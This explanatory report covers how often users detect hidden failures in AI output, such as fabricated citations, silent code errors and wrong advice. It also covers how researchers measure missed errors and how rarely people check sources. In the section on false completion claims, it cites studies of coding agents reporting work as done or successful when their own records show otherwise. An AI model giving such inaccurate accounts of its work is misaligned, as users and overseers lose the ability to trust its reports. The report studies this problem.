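# How often users notice hidden failures in AI output

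## What is a hidden failure, and how can missed ones be counted?

Generative AI systems produce text, code and advice on request. Some of them, known as agents, also carry out whole tasks on a computer by editing files and running commands. Some AI failures are obvious, such as a new program that crashes on its first run or a chatbot that refuses to answer. A *hidden failure* is an AI output that is wrong or incomplete but gives its user no obvious sign of it.

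A user who misses a hidden failure passes it on, for example in a court filing or a software release, and has no reason to complain, so the company that built the system may not hear about it. How often users notice hidden failures therefore affects both how much harm the failures do and how much pressure developers face to prevent them.

"Hidden failure" is a broader term than "hallucination", which *New Sources of Inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) uses for AI outputs that appear plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. A hidden failure may contain nothing invented, as when an AI edits the wrong file or leaves a job half done.

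### Four kinds of hidden failure

A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a work, case or quotation that does not exist. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) mentions a lawyer whose legal document, drafted with ChatGPT, included an invented precedent. Such a reference has names and a date in the right format, so the reader has to look it up to discover that it is fabricated.

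A *silent code error* is a fault in code that runs without an error message but does the wrong thing or is insecure. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes one from the firm's own work. When the firm's tool for finding copied code crashed, the developer running it asked the AI model Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function, rewrote it and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The change stopped the crash but introduced a silent error, because the tool now found nothing, whatever code it searched. The tool's author discovered this only by running the new version, whose automated tests also failed. The original crash happened because two of the developer's files had names that differed only in capital letters, which the Mac file system treats as the same name.

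*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which AI agents repaired code, and confirmed 170 silent failures. Tests and review by another AI model were not enough to detect them.

A *false completion claim* is an agent's report of work or success that its own records contradict or do not support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose database lacked its tables. The agent added code to create them and announced that they would now exist, but the routine that received the database commands discarded them all, so the tables were never created. In another case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". Most of this work was real, but the agent had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the change the user had asked for never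 arrived. Other reports claim more than the evidence supports. *AgentSWE* (2026) found agents vouching for code that had never run in its final form.

*Wrong advice* is the broadest kind of hidden failure. Shao cites Air Canada's chatbot, which misled a customer about bereavement fares. The incident led to the legal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. When a chatbot explains a refund policy clearly and politely, a passenger can't tell from the text alone whether the explanation is correct.

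Visible failures are much easier to count because software reports them automatically. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 errors that had stopped AI-written code from compiling or running. The analysis does not cover code that ran but gave the wrong output, because detecting those failures requires someone to know the correct output. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) noted in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that programming errors often cause crashes, whereas spreadsheet errors usually just give incorrect numbers. In their view, spreadsheet users therefore lacked the feedback that had taught programmers to test their work.

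### From failure to complaint

Four rates connect a failure to a complaint about it. The *failure rate*, *f*, is the share of outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. The *checking rate*, *c*, is the share of outputs that the user makes some effort to verify. A check may or may not expose the fault, and *n* is the chance that it does. Finally, *r* is the chance that a user who has noticed an error reports it. Out of *N* outputs, the expected number of complaints is

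*N* × *f* × *c* × *n* × *r*.

The *detection rate*, the share of failures that the user notices, is about *c* × *n*. The figures below are invented to illustrate how quickly the numbers shrink.

| Stage | Rate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | | 1,000 |
| Failures | *f* = 10% | 100 |
| Failures that the user checks | *c* = 40% | 40 |
| Failures that the user notices | *n* = 50% | 20 |
| Failures that the user reports | *r* = 5% | 1 |

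Eighty failures go unnoticed, sixty because nobody checked them and twenty because a check missed them. If the user corrects the twenty that were noticed, 8% of the finished work is still wrong.

The developer sees one complaint per thousand outputs, but can't calculate from that how many failures users missed. A far better product, with ten failures per thousand outputs, would also get one complaint if its users noticed every failure and reported a tenth of them. A fall in complaints doesn't necessarily mean that users are catching more failures or that the product is safe. Suppose a new version halves the failure rate to 5%, and users are so impressed that they stop checking. Unnoticed failures per thousand outputs drop from eighty to fifty, which is a real gain, but complaints and the detection rate both drop to zero.

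The formula omits errors that people sometimes notice without deliberately checking, such as an obviously wrong price. If *s* is the chance of noticing an unchecked failure this way, the detection rate becomes *c* × *n* + (1 − *c*) × *s*. With *s* at 5%, the user in the example would notice three of the sixty unchecked failures, and the detection rate would rise from 20% to 23%. In both formulas, *c* is the checking rate among failures, which is harder to observe than the overall checking rate. The two rates can differ because people choose what to check. The rate among failures is higher if people check the outputs that look doubtful and those outputs are wrong more often. It is lower if the failures look especially convincing.

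### Ways of counting what nobody noticed

Users don't complain about the eighty failures they didn't notice, so a researcher needs a way to find them that doesn't rely on users. Several methods exist, but some overcount these failures and others undercount them.

A researcher can estimate how many errors a reviewer missed by planting known errors in an output and counting how many of them the reviewer finds. Aurigemma and Panko trace the method to Mills, who used it in 1972 to estimate how many faults remained in a program. If a reviewer finds 10 of 20 planted errors and 15 genuine ones, the detection rate is about 50%, so the program probably held about 30 genuine errors, of which about 15 remain.

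That inference holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) also singles out this assumption. People who plant errors tend to choose simple ones and to overlook kinds that arise naturally. In one spreadsheet experiment that Aurigemma and Panko describe, 65 people searched for 15 planted errors and found 37% of them on average. Only 2% of the participants found a date problem, while 58% found an omitted variable, so a different selection of errors would have produced a different average. Aurigemma and Panko then ran their own study on spreadsheets containing mistakes that students had made while building them. Detection rates were comparable to those in planted-error studies. This supports the assumption for spreadsheets, but it may not hold for AI output, whose errors may be unlike those that people make.

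Another weakness of planted-error studies is that they usually contain too many errors. People miss a target more often when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Training does not remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport security officers show it too. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When one image in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. All of this evidence comes from tasks with images, and reading may differ. Still, an experiment in which half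 of the answers are wrong probably overstates how often users would notice failures in a product that fails one time in ten or one time in a hundred.

Participants in such experiments also know that their task is to find errors. Their checking rate is close to 100%, so the experiments estimate *n* and provide little information about *c* × *n*, the rate at which people notice errors in ordinary use.

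To get closer to ordinary use, a researcher can let people use a chatbot as they normally would and **secretly falsify some of its answers**. Nobody has asked the participants to check, so the experiment measures both whether they decide to check and whether they find the error when they do. The errors and their frequency are still artificial. Ethics also limits the stakes, since a researcher can't ethically give patients false medical advice to see whether they notice.

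The study by Nahar and colleagues partly matched this design. They showed 419 people question-and-answer pairs from ChatGPT, some genuine, some with small fabrications and some with gross ones. Participants could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy. The reactions came first because a question about accuracy can change how people react. But each participant saw eighteen answers in a row, so they soon knew the question was coming, and twelve of the eighteen were false.

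**Audits of real logs** examine failures that happened in actual use. Researchers review records of past conversations and judge what went wrong, with as much time and help as they need. Their findings depend on how they choose the cases. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents. They counted a failure only where the programmer's messages showed *pushback*, meaning that the programmer corrected, rejected or complained about what the agent had done. The study can show what people catch, but it cannot give a detection rate because it leaves out every failure that the programmer missed, as well as those the programmer silently rejected or fixed by hand.

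Yang and colleagues collected false reports in two ways. They built a catalogue from cases that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted. They also drew a random sample of 435 work reports and compared each with the agent's records, whether or not the user had objected; 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Only the random sample includes failures that nobody noticed. Calculating a detection rate from it would require checking whether the user noticed each failure in the sample.

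A user's silence is weak evidence that they missed a failure. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It marked 62,557 as containing some failure. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. The 79% is not a rate of unnoticed failures, because a user who spots a mistake and leaves without commenting also counts as silent. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so wrote nothing after seeing the answer. Among longer conversations with failures, the silent share fell to 50%.

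The auditors also make mistakes. Tang and colleagues first had an AI model extract 29,896 apparent failures, and a second pass kept 53.9% of them. The rejected cases included some in which the programmer had never expressed dissatisfaction and others in which the model had attributed to the agent a failure that the log could not show. Human experts reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and accepted 93%. Potts and Sudhof report that two AI models agreed on 94% of their failure labels, but both models can make the same mistake.

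**Excess over a baseline.** Some errors occurred at a steady rate before AI. If the rate rises once people adopt AI tools, the excess estimates how many errors the tools added. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to count fabricated references in scientific papers. The method works on millions of documents and needs no cooperation from users. It cannot show whether any single error came from an AI system, and the excess includes the effects of anything else that changed in the same years. The excess also leaves out errors that the author caught before publication, so it measures only the failures that remain, roughly *f* × (1 − *c* × *n*). Calculating a detection rate therefore requires knowing *f* from another source. For example, if a tool gets 10% of its references wrong and 8% of the references in the finished papers are still wrong, the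 authors caught about a fifth of the errors.

Surveys are the cheapest method. People can say whether they usually check AI output or have ever reported an error, though they may overstate both. They cannot say how many errors they missed, and some do not know they were using AI. Shao cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realised it.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

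An audit can miss failures that the auditor is unable to find. *Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate how many were missed. It is borrowed from ecologists, who count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) names the standard formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, and credits Eick and colleagues with bringing it to software inspection.

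Suppose that two reviewers read the same set of AI outputs separately. Reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 12 errors appear on both lists. B found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If A's errors are a fair sample of all the errors, then B finds 40% of everything, and B's 24 errors must be 40% of the total. The total is therefore 60:

(30 × 24) / 12 = 60.

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different errors, which leaves 18 that both missed. The smaller the overlap between their findings, the more errors the formula estimates they missed. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Small counts also make the estimate unstable, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable results.

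The weak point is the assumption of "a fair sample", which requires that an error A found is no easier for B to find than one A missed. In practice, some errors are easy for everybody to find and others are hard for everybody. If each reviewer finds 80% of 50 easy errors and 10% of 50 hard ones, each finds 45 errors, and about 32.5 appear on both lists. The formula then gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 errors, when there are actually 100. The estimate is too low because both reviewers find many of the same easy errors, and this large overlap makes it look as if few errors remain.

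Errors that neither reviewer can find distort the estimate more. If the outputs in the first example also contained 40 citations to real works that do not support the claims made for them, and neither reviewer opened those works, the counts would still be 30, 24 and 12, and the estimate would still be 60. But there would actually be 100 errors, and the reviewers would have missed 58 of them rather than the estimated 18.

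*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts more elaborate versions of the method by whether they allow some errors to be harder to find than others and some reviewers to be better than others. These versions help when errors vary in difficulty, but none can count a kind of error that no reviewer finds any examples of. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise and so overlap less than chance would predict, but an underestimate is more likely among reviewers with the same training and habits.

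In the blood-cell experiment, Epping and colleagues combined the students' judgements by majority vote, seven to an image. The vote did better than individual students in most conditions. But when only one image in ten was cancerous, the majority missed more cancers than the average student did, because the students tended to make the same error and voting amplified it. Two AI reviewers built on similar models may well have the same problem.

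### Noticing, accepting and false alarms

A user can notice an error and use the output anyway. A programmer may see that a script will fail on empty files but keep it because there are no empty files. A clerk may see that the system's decision is wrong but have no authority to change it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives four requirements for an effective overseer: epistemic access (being in a position to know what the system is doing), the power to intervene, self-control and fitting intentions. Only the first concerns noticing, so an overseer who lacks the others can notice an error and still let it through.

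Users may notice an error and accept the output anyway, so a study that counts every accepted error as unnoticed understates detection. The distinction also affects the remedy, because displaying errors more clearly doesn't help someone who already noticed them. Researchers can separate the two cases by asking people afterwards what they saw, but being asked may prompt people to look again.

A *false alarm*, the opposite of a missed error, is a correct output that a person judges to be wrong. Someone who rejects every output will have a detection rate of 100%, so the detection rate alone does not show how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that people who trust a system too much fail to detect its errors, while people who trust it too little override accurate outputs.

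Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates *sensitivity*, how well a person tells bad outputs from good ones, from the *criterion*, how much evidence the person needs before rejecting an output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to monitoring AI systems, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same two measures for AI models that oversee other AI models. Sensitivity, written *d′*, equals *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the detection rate, *F* is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve.

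Return to the thousand outputs with a hundred failures among them, and give them to two invented reviewers, one strict and one lenient.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures rejected, of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 900 | 270 | 45 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 23% | 57% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.37 | 1.90 |

The strict reviewer catches 80% of failures and the lenient one 60%, but the lenient reviewer is better at telling good work from bad. The strict one catches more only by rejecting nearly a third of the good work. Which reviewer an organisation should prefer depends on how much harm missed failures and false alarms would do. If a missed failure could kill someone, 20 more detections may justify 225 extra false alarms. In an office, that many extra false alarms may lead everyone to ignore the reviewer.

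The same problem arises in judging any measure meant to help people notice more failures. A warning label might raise detection only by making readers suspicious of everything. Nahar and colleagues could test for this because they mixed genuine answers with falsified ones. Their warning lowered ratings of the false answers and did not significantly change ratings of the genuine ones.

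## How often do people check AI output?

Most users say in surveys that they check AI output at least some of the time, but studies that observe users find that few open the sources an AI system cites. Part of the gap arises because the surveys measure how many people check at all, not how many outputs they check.

### What people say

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute asked an open question about whether people check generative AI results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

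People meant different things by checking. About a quarter described comparing the output with other sources, usually by using a search engine or opening the links the AI supplied. A few asked a second AI tool or a human expert. Others read the text for relevance, grammar or tone, which would not expose a plausible but false date. Some people who compare sources probably didn't mention it in their short answers, so the true share is likely higher than a quarter.

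Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that these users may skip the check when an output contains only errors that are hard to spot.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% includes anyone who had ever relied on output this way; 24% had done so rarely and 42% sometimes or more often. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites the 66% as the share of employees who rely on AI output without verifying it, which wrongly suggests that they all do so regularly. The survey also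 asked about five careful habits, including verifying accuracy before using an output. On average, about half of the employees practised these habits most of the time or always.

Other surveys use different wording, so their figures are not directly comparable. Ryser and colleagues cite an index by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI content; in Germany, 27% do. A survey by the careers site Resume Now found that 35% of US workers rarely or only occasionally check AI work, according to Allwork.Space's *One in three workers skip reviewing AI output putting accuracy at risk* (2026). Kelley and colleagues mention a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Its respondents described checking output against cited or independent sources, but said that lack of time and other barriers limited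 how critically they could think.

Gillespie and colleagues warn that even anonymous respondents may understate careless use because they want to look responsible. Even honest answers would leave it uncertain what share of outputs users check. Suppose 13% of users check everything, 62% check one output in ten and 25% check nothing. If they all use AI equally often, they check about 19% of outputs, although 75% of them can truthfully say they check at least sometimes. The rate would be lower if the people who trust AI most also use it most.

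### What people do

Clicks on cited sources are one kind of checking that researchers can measure directly. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Pew Research Center, 2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to share their data. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages, and on an ordinary result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

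PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports that Google objected to Pew's method as flawed and its set of searches as unrepresentative. The method does have limits. Pew knew which pages people visited but not what they saw on them, so it re-ran the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary. It also collected only the first three sources in each summary and could have missed clicks on others.

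Another difficulty is that summaries appear more often for long searches and questions, which may attract fewer clicks anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) adjusted for features of the search that make a summary more likely and still found fewer clicks when one appeared. It also put clicks on cited sources at about 1%. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) provides better evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. It reports a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users, in which Agarwal and Sen found that summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results.

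The 1% figure shows that people rarely go straight from an AI summary to its sources, but it doesn't measure how often they check the summary. Some already know enough to judge the answer, and others run a second search. Many searches also matter too little to justify a check. Some of the people who do click want to read more and have no doubts about the summary.

People click on references more when they are asked to judge accuracy, but still not often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates asked nine AI chatbots questions and evaluated the accuracy of the answers. The instructions did not mention references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5,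 even for some systems whose references were less accurate. Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate, but they had a reason to check that ordinary users often lack.

Conversation logs show another kind of checking, where the user questions the AI directly. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. An AI model identified which of 11 user behaviours appeared in each conversation, including checking facts and questioning Claude's reasoning. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code. The share of users who clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher in these conversations than in the others, but users scrutinised the result less. The share who checked facts was 3.7 points lower, the share who questioned the reasoning 3.1 points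 lower, and the share who pointed out missing context 5.2 points lower.

These figures are percentage-point differences between two groups of conversations. They do not mean that 3.7% of users checked facts, or that fact-checking fell by 3.7% of its former level. A drop of 3.7 points would be small if half of all conversations included a fact-check, but large if only one in twelve did.

The logs also omit any check made outside the chat. A user can try out an app Claude made, for example, or send a report to a colleague. Such checks may be more common for artifacts than for ordinary answers, so the apparent fall in scrutiny could just mean that people are checking artifacts where Anthropic can't observe it. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app. On the other hand, the sample may overstate how often people check,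 because it contained only conversations with several exchanges and so left out everyone who took the first answer and left.

### Why people skip checks

Checking takes time, and people often use AI to save time. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others said they used AI only for unimportant things, or that they had checked at first and stopped once the answers seemed reliable. Of the 187 AI chatbot users whom Ryser and colleagues questioned, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 11% said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation, for example by trusting answers less when making an important decision.

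Skipping a check can be a sensible choice. With the failure rate *f* and the chance *n* that a check exposes a failure, a check that takes *k* minutes is worthwhile if

*k* < *f* × *n* × *L*,

where *L* is the time the user would lose if the error went through. If 10% of outputs are wrong and a check exposes half of the errors, a ten-minute check pays only when an uncaught error would cost more than 200 minutes. If the product improves until 1% of outputs are wrong, the error would have to cost more than 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. More reliable products therefore give users less reason to check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises this possibility, and adds that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saved in the first place.

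But users have to guess *f*, and polished writing can make them guess too low. Anthropic suggests this as one possible reason why users scrutinize artifacts less, since people may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. Trust also seems to discourage scrutiny. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, employees with more trust in AI engaged with it less critically, while those who knew more about AI engaged more critically. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically most of the time (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report using AI carelessly or inappropriately (63% against 46%).

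People also have less reason to check AI output when someone else has to deal with the errors. If an error has no consequences for the sender, *L* is close to zero and no check is worth the time. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work downstream to other people. One complained about colleagues who forward polished drafts without verifying them, which leaves the recipient to find the errors. Another objected even when the sender labelled a draft as AI-generated and asked the recipient to verify it, because the sender was still handing over the checking.

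In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) tested whether people check less carefully when they do not expect to be held accountable. They ran six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contradicted facts that participants had just read. One claimed that the shop was open around the clock, and the other promised free shipping on every order. Le and Kunz told some participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told others that only basic checks were required and that the posts could go out without a manager's review.

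Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and higher scorers were more likely to accept the two false posts. Complacency made no significant difference to how often they accepted the two correct ones. The pattern appeared again when 160 retail workers reviewed an AI summary of customer feedback in which the AI had invented a compliment about colour options. In a later experiment, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the task was complex and the participant also had several urgent jobs.

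This research supports the claim that people who don't expect to answer for a check tend to be less careful about it. Axios goes somewhat further than the evidence when it summarises the research as showing that service workers neglect checks mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors. Most of the experiments used online participants in imagined jobs, and the analysis relied on how accountable people felt, which may reflect their personality as well as the instructions they received. The experiments also did not compare accountability with every other possible cause, such as the time and effort checking takes.

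### What checking looks like in practice

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use AI chatbots for half an hour each. Participants chose tasks they had already planned to do with AI, such as finding papers or summarising one, and thought aloud as they worked. They knew the study was about how they looked for information, but not that it was about verification.

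Even these researchers, whose work depends on accurate sources, checked selectively. They were stricter when looking for literature than when looking for ideas. Several checked summaries of papers they already knew but accepted summaries of unfamiliar ones, where they were less able to spot a mistake without checking. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass without checking further. One saw that the AI had named the wrong version of a model but decided the difference did not matter for her purpose.

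Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or another piece of research. That saves effort on material they never use, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. A half-hour session is too short to show how often people do check later. The observers also couldn't see every decision to skip a check, because people often make such decisions quickly and without comment.

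When participants did check, they usually had to leave the chatbot. They searched for papers in Google Scholar, looked up authors, or opened a source to find the passage behind a claim. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then searched for "mind perception" and found the idea. Others failed to find a passage because the AI had reworded it or they couldn't remember its exact wording. Some asked a second AI tool, and one tested a chatbot's arithmetic by running the calculation in code.

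Some checks relied on the same system the participant was trying to check. One participant asked a chatbot for sources three times and received fabricated references in a convincing academic format. Another rejected a paper because an AI research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

A check that found no error could also discourage further checks. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations from ChatGPT before, looked up the second quotation in a conversation and found its wording in the paper. She did not look up the first quotation or the two later ones.

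## How often are fabricated citations noticed?

A fabricated citation is one of the easiest hidden failures to expose, because a search for the title usually shows whether the work exists. In science, several people can run that search: the author, often a moderator at a preprint server (a website where researchers post papers before a journal accepts them), the peer reviewers and the journal's staff. Good evidence shows that some fabricated citations get past all of them, but the evidence on what share each of them catches is much weaker.

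### How many reach finished papers

Zhao and colleagues used the excess-over-baseline method to audit 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three preprint servers: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences).

The audit tested only whether a work with the cited title exists. Software took the title from each reference and looked for a close match in the large scholarly databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found one for 95.1% of references. Many of the others were websites or news articles, or had titles that the software had misread. An AI model removed the non-academic items, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. It then cleaned up the remaining titles for a second search, which cut the share to 1.54%. The last step was a Google Scholar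 search, which a reference passed if the results listed a clear match or showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title.

Some real works fail all of these searches, and untraceable references are older than ChatGPT. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 security paper that cites a 2021 conference article that does not appear in the proceedings. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the rise in the share of unmatched references above its earlier level, which had been fairly steady until late 2022. If 5 references in 1,000 matched nothing before ChatGPT and 9 in 1,000 match nothing now, the estimate is 4 fabrications per 1,000.

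By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. The rise was spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing grew by only 0.1 points.

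The estimate could be too low, because references with real titles but invented authors count as matched, as do fabricated references that several papers have copied. It could be too high if something else made references harder to match after 2022, such as slower indexing of new papers. AI use is probably the main cause, since fabrication rates were higher in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing. Resnik and Hosseini (2026) also suspect that human researchers rarely invent citations (*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*).

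A second audit, by Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University, found far fewer likely fakes. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that their study in *The Lancet* identified 4,046 among 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Both teams found a steep rise, but Topaz and colleagues classified references individually, which tends to leave out doubtful cases, while the excess method includes them. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of Zhao and colleagues' monthly total, so the figure of 146,932 is much less certain than it looks.

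### What authors catch

These counts include only the fabrications that authors failed to remove. Comparing them with tests of AI models could exaggerate how many authors did remove. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which 19.9% to 91.4% of AI-generated references were fabricated, and Xu and colleagues found rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models. Finished arXiv papers contain one fabricated reference in 250, so if models fabricate roughly one in five or more, the comparison would suggest that authors catch nearly all of them.

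The trouble is that most references in a paper may never have come from an AI system. Let *a* be the share that did, *f* the failure rate among them and *d* the share of fabrications that the author removes. The fabricated share of the finished reference list is then roughly

*a* × *f* × (1 − *d*).

Only the result, 0.39% on arXiv, has been estimated from real papers. The table shows the values of *d* that would produce this result under different assumptions.

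| Share of references from AI (*a*) | *d* if *f* = 20% | *d* if *f* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 96% |
| 5% | 61% | 84% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 61% |

The same finished papers could therefore come from authors who remove almost every fabrication or from authors who remove almost none. The comparison gives an upper limit on *d* but no useful lower limit. Even the upper limit depends on a value of *f* from tests that may not resemble ordinary use. For example, an AI tool that searches the web may produce far fewer fabrications than a model working from memory. Authors also delete references because they are irrelevant or the list is too long, so they remove some fabrications without realizing they are fabricated.

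The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes a classroom exercise in which chemistry students wrote essays with AI and had to verify every reference it suggested. A lecture had warned them about fabrications and taught them how to check. Of 456 AI-generated citations, 47% contained at least one fabricated element, most often a wrong year, issue or volume. Students often spent more than an hour verifying references, yet 49% of their final reports still contained fabricated ones.

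The students may have missed far fewer than half of the fabrications. A student who starts with ten and has a 93% chance of catching each one will still leave at least one in the essay about half the time. But the students had clear instructions, training and a grade at stake, and many authors have less reason to check. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% said they copy reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 17.3% said they cite papers an AI has suggested without reading them. Still, 41.3% of the AI users said they came across fabricated citations often or very often, so authors do notice some of them.

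Zhao and colleagues also compared papers with unmatched references to similar papers from the same field and month. For each paper, they looked at the last-named author, who in many fields is the senior one. After adjusting for ordinary matching errors, they found that last authors on papers with fabricated citations had published 62% less on arXiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central before 2023. Fabrication rates were highest for solo authors and small teams, and fell sharply as teams grew.

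These differences may arise because some authors are better at noticing fabricated citations. An experienced author is more likely to know that a supposed classic in the field does not exist, and each co-author is another person who might notice. The differences may also arise because some authors had more AI text to check. By 2025 the less experienced authors had caught up with the comparison group in output, as they might if they relied heavily on AI. The data can't separate a low detection rate from a large number of AI-generated references.

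### What moderators, reviewers and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated citations submitted to arXiv passed moderation. In the 30,981 rejected manuscripts they had access to, the fabrication rate was 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts.

The other 21.2% were in manuscripts that moderators rejected, which does not show that moderators noticed them. Moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, and they may reject a poor manuscript without checking its references. If the two estimates describe the same manuscripts, the rejected ones held only about 6% of all references but 21% of the fabricated ones. Rejecting the same number of references at random would have stopped about 6% of the fabrications. The difference could arise simply because careless references tend to appear in papers with other faults.

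Peer reviewers read more closely, but conference audits show that they also let fabrications through. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero, which sells detection software, found the citations by scanning 4,841 accepted papers and then checking the matches by hand. Two of the citations were obviously unfinished, including one that listed its author as "Firstname Lastname".

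In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing. They found at least one fabricated citation in each of 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference, 3.7% of papers were affected. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search focused on references that mentioned arXiv or these conferences' own publications.

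The numbers are smaller in computing education. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) confirmed 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's main conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The 17 came from only seven publications, so one or two careless teams could account for much of the increase.

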